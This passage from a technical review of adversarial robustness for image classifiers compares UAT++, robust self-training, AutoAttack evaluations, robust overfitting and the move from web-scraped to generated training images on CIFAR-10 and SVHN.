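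$$\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

An untargeted attack on the margin loss pushes at every step toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, even if no permitted change can make that class win. MultiTargeted instead runs a separate attack for each wrong class $t$ and keeps the most damaging result. Each attack tries to increase $z_t - z_y$, the score of class $t$ minus the score of the correct class $y$.

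Gowal and colleagues illustrate the difference with three classes and an input that is a single number. Raising the number brings one wrong class's score closer to the true class's score, but never above it within the perturbation radius. Lowering the number pushes the other wrong class's score above the true one. From a random starting point, PGD raises the number half the time and fails, so with two attempts it succeeds in 75% of cases. MultiTargeted makes one attempt for each wrong class and always succeeds. They prove that it finds the worst permitted change for any linear classifier, as long as it makes at least one attempt per wrong class. This guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, and ordinary PGD does better in some artificial cases.

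Uesato and colleagues ran the MultiTargeted attack for 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points for each wrong class, or 36,000 steps per image with nine wrong classes. Their most robust network had an accuracy of 63.65% under the twenty-step attack, 61.10% under a much longer PGD attack with random restarts, and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. Computation alone does not explain the last drop. On an earlier version of this network, PGD with 1,000 starting points and 100 steps from each took more steps than MultiTargeted, but it lowered accuracy by only about a third of a point compared with PGD from 20 starting points.

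A large gap between attacks can be a sign of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients do little to help an attack find the damaging changes that exist. Uesato and colleagues checked for this with SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope of the loss by trying many random changes instead of using the network's gradients. Accuracy was about three points higher under SPSA than under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only a few images.

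Uesato and colleagues also plotted the loss around four images on which MultiTargeted had succeeded and PGD had not. The surfaces were smooth, but large parts sloped toward a change to the image that did not fool the network, much as in the three-class example. On randomly chosen images, PGD ended at nearly the same loss from every starting point. On two of the images where only MultiTargeted had worked, the final loss varied, which they took as evidence of some gradient masking. They found no sign that another attack would do better than MultiTargeted.

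### Web images on top of all the labels

In the largest experiment, Uesato and colleagues tested whether UAT++ could beat TRADES, the best method at the time. UAT++ used the full labeled CIFAR-10 training set and one of the three sets of web images. All the networks were wide residual networks, a standard design for image classifiers, and differed in their number of layers.

| Method | Web images | Layers | Natural accuracy | Twenty-step attack | MultiTargeted |
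|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, reimplemented | none | 34 | 87.08% | 52.93% | 47.10% |
| TRADES | none | 34 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++ | 100,000 | 34 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 | 34 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++ | 500,000 | 34 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 | 70 | 86.75% | 62.89% | 55.04% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 | 106 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

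With a 34-layer network and 200,000 web images, UAT++ beat TRADES by 5.07 points under the twenty-step attack but by only 0.77 points under the stronger MultiTargeted attack. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 53% has a standard error of about half a point, so a gain of 0.77 could be largely chance. Switching to MultiTargeted lowered accuracy by 8.83 points for UAT++ and 4.53 for TRADES, so the twenty-step attack had overstated the robustness of UAT++ more than that of TRADES.

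This also matters for the experiments with few labels, which Uesato and colleagues evaluated only with the twenty-step attack. The comparison with the oracle probably still holds, since the oracle trained on the same images. The gain of 21.6 points over the CIFAR-10 baseline might well be smaller under MultiTargeted, but it is too large to disappear.

In the abstract, Uesato and colleagues report a 4% improvement over the previous best result. This is the 3.72-point difference between TRADES with 34 layers and UAT++ with 106. They did not train TRADES or any other baseline at that depth, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference comes from the web images. They used deeper networks because the 34-layer one had low robust accuracy even on the enlarged training set, which suggests it was too small for so many images. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone does not have this problem,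 so TRADES might have gained less from extra layers, but only training a deeper TRADES network could confirm this.

Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained their network on additional labeled images from ImageNet. Its robust accuracy was at most 52.9% under a long PGD attack and would probably be lower under the MultiTargeted attack. UAT++ with 34 layers reached 53.35% under MultiTargeted. Unlabeled images close to the ten classes were therefore at least as useful as ImageNet's labeled images, most of which belong to other classes.

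UAT++ did worse with 500,000 web images than with 200,000. Its accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack was 3.59 points below that of TRADES, and its natural accuracy was more than seven points lower than with 200,000 images. Uesato and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger set's higher proportion of images that do not resemble CIFAR-10.

In the NeurIPS reviews, Reviewer 2 objected that this explanation weakened the paper's own argument. The paper had presented the experiment as a test of whether UAT is robust to such a shift in the data and can make full use of uncurated images, and it cannot make full use of them if more web images make the classifier worse. The reviewer later wrote that the authors' reply had addressed this concern too. The drop remains in the published results and is slightly larger than in the first version. UAT++ benefits from web images only after a filter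 has removed most of the unsuitable ones, and the right strictness for the filter has to be found by trial.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, at MIT and New York University, withdrew the collection in the summer of 2020, after Prabhu and Birhane (2020) showed in *Large image datasets* that its categories included racist slurs. The search words were nouns from WordNet, and nobody had removed the offensive ones. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labeled with a slur for Black people, and the collection contained pornographic pictures taken without consent.

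The creators apologized and explained that the images were too many and too small for people to check by hand. In the statement quoted in Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist sexist vulgar labels*, they said they would not put the collection back online and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

The experiments with few labels and with wrong pseudo-labels use only CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so anyone can still repeat them. DeepMind also released a trained network from the experiments with web images, which other researchers can test against new attacks. Repeating the filtering, or varying it to find out why 500,000 images gave worse results than 200,000, requires the full collection, and anyone who still has a copy would have to ignore its creators' request.

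Some researchers still use extracts made before the dataset was withdrawn. *HALO* (2025), which presents a method for detecting inputs unlike the training data, relies on the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues selected. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind instead trained generative models on only the original CIFAR-10 training set and used the generated images as the additional data.

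## Robust self-training by Carmon and colleagues, and later tests

While the DeepMind researchers were developing UAT, Carmon and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley arrived independently at nearly the same method, which they called robust self-training (RST). One of them was Ludwig Schmidt, the first author of the theorem that both groups started from. RST has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labeled images in the ordinary way, without attacks.
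2. Use this classifier to give every unlabeled image a pseudo-label.
3. Train a second network for robustness on the labeled and pseudo-labeled images together.

UAT-FT takes the same steps, and Uesato and colleagues describe the two methods as nearly equivalent. They differ in the loss used in the third step. RST uses the TRADES loss, here for an image x with label or pseudo-label y:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RST}} = -\log p_\theta(y|x) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)$$

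In the same notation, the loss of UAT++ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UAT++}} = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log p_\theta(y|x') + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)$$

RST trains the network to classify the unmodified image correctly and relies on the smoothness term for robustness. UAT++ has the same smoothness term but also trains the network to classify the worst-case altered image correctly.

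Carmon and colleagues also tried using the unlabeled images only in the smoothness term, without pseudo-labels, much as UAT-OT does. This reached 56.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.5% for RST and 55.4% for TRADES without extra images. They suggest that pseudo-labels work better because they come from a classifier with 96% natural accuracy, while a robust network never becomes accurate enough to produce equally good targets for itself. This would also explain UAT-OT's weaker results on CIFAR-10.

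### A theorem for noisier data

Both papers prove that unlabeled data can replace most labels in the Gaussian model. Uesato and colleagues need only one label, but they keep the noise low enough for that label to give a very accurate base classifier. Carmon and colleagues raise the noise to σ = (n₀d)^{1/4}, so that even a classifier with an error of one third takes about n₀ labeled examples. With n₀ labels and ñ unlabeled points, self-training then satisfies

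$$\tilde n \ge 288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{expected robust error} \le 0.1\%$$

as long as d is large enough compared with n₀. For n₀ = 1, the required number of points grows with √d, as in the DeepMind theorem, although the noise is 32 times the most that theorem allows. The corresponding guarantee for labeled data needs 4ε²√(n₀d) examples, so by these formulas it takes 72 times as many points to do without the labels. This version is closer to practice, since nobody can train a useful CIFAR-10 classifier from one image.

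Carmon and colleagues also analyzed the case where only a fraction α of the unlabeled points belongs to either class and the rest are pure noise. These irrelevant points add no signal, so including them shrinks the average signal to α times its former size. The noise in the average falls only with the square root of the number of points, so the total number of points has to grow by a factor of 1/α² to compensate. If half the points are irrelevant, self-training needs four times as many points in total and twice as many relevant ones. A matching lower bound shows that this algorithm cannot improve on the 1/α² factor by more than a constant.

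### How relevant the web images have to be

The two groups selected images from 80 Million Tiny Images differently. Uesato and colleagues filtered by search word and then by a classifier's confidence. Instead of filtering by search word, Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with eleven classes, the ten of CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. They used a million random images whose search words did not occur in CIFAR-10 for the eleventh class. The classifier distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other web images with 93.8% accuracy. After removing near-duplicates of the test images, they ran it on the remaining 65.8 million images and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring ones for each CIFAR-10 class. They estimate that 90–95% of the selected images are relevant, though many labeled as frogs or deer show something else.

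To measure the effect of irrelevant images, they replaced part of this set with random web images, keeping the total at 500,000, and trained a smaller network on each mixture. Robust accuracy improved almost as much with 80% relevant images as with 100%, and it still improved noticeably with 50%. With only random images the gain was negligible, but robust accuracy did not fall below that of the same network trained without extra data.

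This casts some doubt on the DeepMind explanation for why UAT++ did worse than TRADES with 500,000 web images. Uesato and colleagues blamed images unlike CIFAR-10, yet a set made up almost entirely of such images did not hurt RST. That may be because RST gives each web image only a tenth of the weight of a labeled one. The largest DeepMind set also contained duplicates, because some classes had too few suitable images.

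### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues trained a 28-layer network on all 50,000 labeled images and the 500,000 web images. They tuned a PGD attack against it, with 40 steps from each of five starting points. The network's robust accuracy under this attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, and its natural accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 84.9%.

They also trained the 28-layer network with TRADES but without the web images, keeping the version that did best on validation images. It reached 54.1%, so the web images added about eight points. A random 100,000 of the web images gave about half that gain.

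With 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels, RST was about as robust as TRADES with all 50,000, and with 2,000 it was only about two points worse. But as in the DeepMind experiments with web images, the classifier that selected the unlabeled images had been trained on all the labels.

SVHN allows a direct comparison between labeled and unlabeled data because it has a main training set of 73,000 images and another 531,000 easier ones. At a radius of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with the main set alone, 86.0% with the extra images unlabeled and 86.4% with their true labels. Pseudo-labels therefore gave 96% of the improvement that true labels gave, compared with 91% for UAT++ on the same dataset. But RST had an easier task, since it started with 73,000 labels instead of 1,000 and only 1.6% of its pseudo-labels were wrong.

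### Guarantees that hold for every attack

A better attack could lower any of these robust accuracies. Only Carmon and colleagues also tested whether unlabeled images improve certified accuracy, the share of test images mathematically guaranteed to withstand any attack within a given radius.

Carmon and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and picks the most frequent answer. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, no change to the image up to a certain overall length can alter the result. To train a classifier for this method, they replaced the worst permitted change in the RST loss with random noise.

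A guarantee against all changes up to a given overall length also covers changes with a small enough limit on each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing each by 2/255 gives an overall length, or radius, of √3072 × 2/255 ≈ 0.435. At this radius, the unlabeled web images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%. On SVHN, certified accuracy at the same radius was 65.0% without the extra images, 69.7% with them unlabeled and 70.0% with them labeled.

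These results show that weak attacks alone do not explain the benefit of unlabeled data. However, 2/255 is only a quarter of the usual radius on CIFAR-10, and smoothing is slow because each prediction requires many passes through the network.

### Two other papers from 2019

Zhai, Cai and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, also studied the Gaussian model, but used principal component analysis instead of pseudo-labels. For neural networks, they treated the current model's predictions as true labels at every training step. Besides removing labels from CIFAR-10, they tried adding the test images, without their labels, to the training set.

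In *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, Najafi, Maeda and colleagues replaced each pseudo-label with weights over the classes that depend on the adversarial loss. They tested this on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with some of the labels removed. Three of the four authors had earlier worked on VAT. Neither group added new images to CIFAR-10, so their networks were not competitive with the best at the time.

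### AutoAttack separates the two methods

In the final tables of the two papers, UAT++ and RST look almost equally robust. Under the twenty-step attack, the 28-layer RST network had a robust accuracy of 63.1%, between those of the 34-layer and 106-layer UAT++ networks. The 106-layer network was about half a point ahead of RST in these tables, but Carmon and colleagues reported a gap of 1.1 points, probably because they took its accuracy from an earlier version of the DeepMind paper. They concluded that the two projects differed in too many ways to show which loss was better.

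A year later, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- a similar attack with a different loss, run separately against each of nine wrong classes
- a search for the smallest change that alters the classification
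- a random search that does not use gradients

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them.

| Network | Natural accuracy | Twenty-step attack | Strongest attack in the original paper | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
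| UAT++, 106 layers | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% | 56.03% |
| RST, 28 layers | 89.69% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 59.53% |

RST came first among the CIFAR-10 networks in the test, and UAT++ came second. TRADES scored 53.08% and the Mądry network 44.04%. The page that accompanies the *AutoAttack* code (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists the DeepMind network under Alayrac's name.

AutoAttack lowered DeepMind's figure for UAT++ by only 0.27 points, so MultiTargeted had already given an accurate estimate. RST lost about three points because Carmon and colleagues had relied on untargeted attacks, but it was still 3.5 points more robust than UAT++. When Croce and Hein switched their second PGD attack from untargeted to targeted, robust accuracy fell by 5.8 points for UAT++ but only 1.1 for RST, so the near tie under the twenty-step attack was misleading.

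### Early stopping as a rival explanation

Another result raised the question of whether extra data was needed. In ordinary training, a network's performance on test images usually improves or holds steady even after the network has memorized the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust test error instead rises late in adversarial training, which they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

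TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4%, so ordinary adversarial training could match it with early stopping alone. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. They concluded that early stopping could account for virtually all recent gains from new training algorithms.

Unlabeled data might then have helped only by preventing robust overfitting, which early stopping does without extra data. The training curves in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) show that robust overfitting does disappear once 500,000 pseudo-labeled images are added.

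But this cannot be the whole benefit. Rice and colleagues found that semi-supervised learning was the only remedy that could improve on early stopping, although its results varied widely from one point in training to the next. The 28-layer network that Carmon and colleagues trained without web images also used early stopping, and it was still eight points less robust than RST.

### A controlled test at DeepMind

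Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) ran the cleanest test of unlabeled data in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. The DeepMind team, which included Uesato and Kohli, trained a 28-layer network ten times with CIFAR-10 alone and ten times with the 500,000 RST web images added. Both sets of runs used early stopping and ordinary adversarial training on labels and pseudo-labels, the same method as UAT-FT. Adding the web images raised average robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41% under a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, and natural accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93%. Robust accuracy varied by only a few tenths of a point across the ten runs, so chance cannot explain the 7.6-point gain.

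The same experiments help explain why RST beat UAT++. Replacing ordinary adversarial training with the TRADES loss, as in RST, raised robust accuracy from 58.41% to 59.45%, so the choice of loss accounts for about one point. Even with the ordinary loss, the 28-layer network did better than the 106-layer UAT++ network, which suggests that the choice of images and the training settings mattered more. TRADES also led by about one point without web images, which contradicts the finding by Rice and colleagues that early stopping makes the two methods equal.

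Gowal and colleagues then varied the web images. They repeated the RST selection with a different classifier and kept 200,000, 500,000 or a million images:

| Web images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000, original RST selection | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 200,000, new selection | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000, new selection | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1,000,000, new selection | 91.00% | 58.89% |

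Increasing the number of images from 200,000 to 500,000 helped, whereas the same increase had made UAT++ worse. Using a million images brought no further gain, presumably because the additional images were less relevant. The difference of 0.23 points between the last two rows is too small to show that the additional images did harm.

The mixing ratio mattered about as much as the selection. RST draws half of each training batch from the labeled images and half from the web images. Gowal and colleagues got the best result with 30% labeled and 70% web images, which raised robust accuracy by 0.95 points. The benefit of the web images gradually disappeared as the labeled share rose above half.

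### From web images to generated ones

After the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, researchers increasingly turned to generative models for additional images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, maintain a public ranking of robust classifiers that grew out of the AutoAttack results, along with a collection of trained networks. Four networks in the collection have the same size, with 70 layers, and show how the source of the images affects the result:

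| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Web images (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Generated images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Generated images, better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training methods varied, so small differences in robust accuracy mean little. Still, models trained with generated images had caught up with those trained with web images by 2021 and were well ahead by 2023.

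The generator behind the 2021 result had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, so its images could not add any information about the classes that the original 50,000 did not contain. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator first, so CIFAR-10 must contain enough information for a robust accuracy of at least 66%. The 57% reached without added images therefore reflects a weakness of adversarial training more than a lack of data. Web images probably helped partly by compensating for the same weakness.

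The newest CIFAR-10 networks in the collection date from 2024. The most robust, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, has 94 layers, a natural accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. RST ranks 35th. The UAT++ network is not in the collection, but its AutoAttack score would put it 57th.

Robustness to small pixel changes does not always carry over to other kinds of change. In an example from Croce and colleagues, RST correctly classified 31.1% of 1,000 test images under heavy artificial fog, while an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4%. However, adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image corruption.

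Robustness now reduces accuracy on unmodified images only slightly. The best network scores about one percentage point below the 94.78% of the ordinary network in the collection. Most of the best network's remaining failures are still unstable predictions. It misclassifies 6.3% of test images without an attack, and an attacker can change its correct answer on another 20%.
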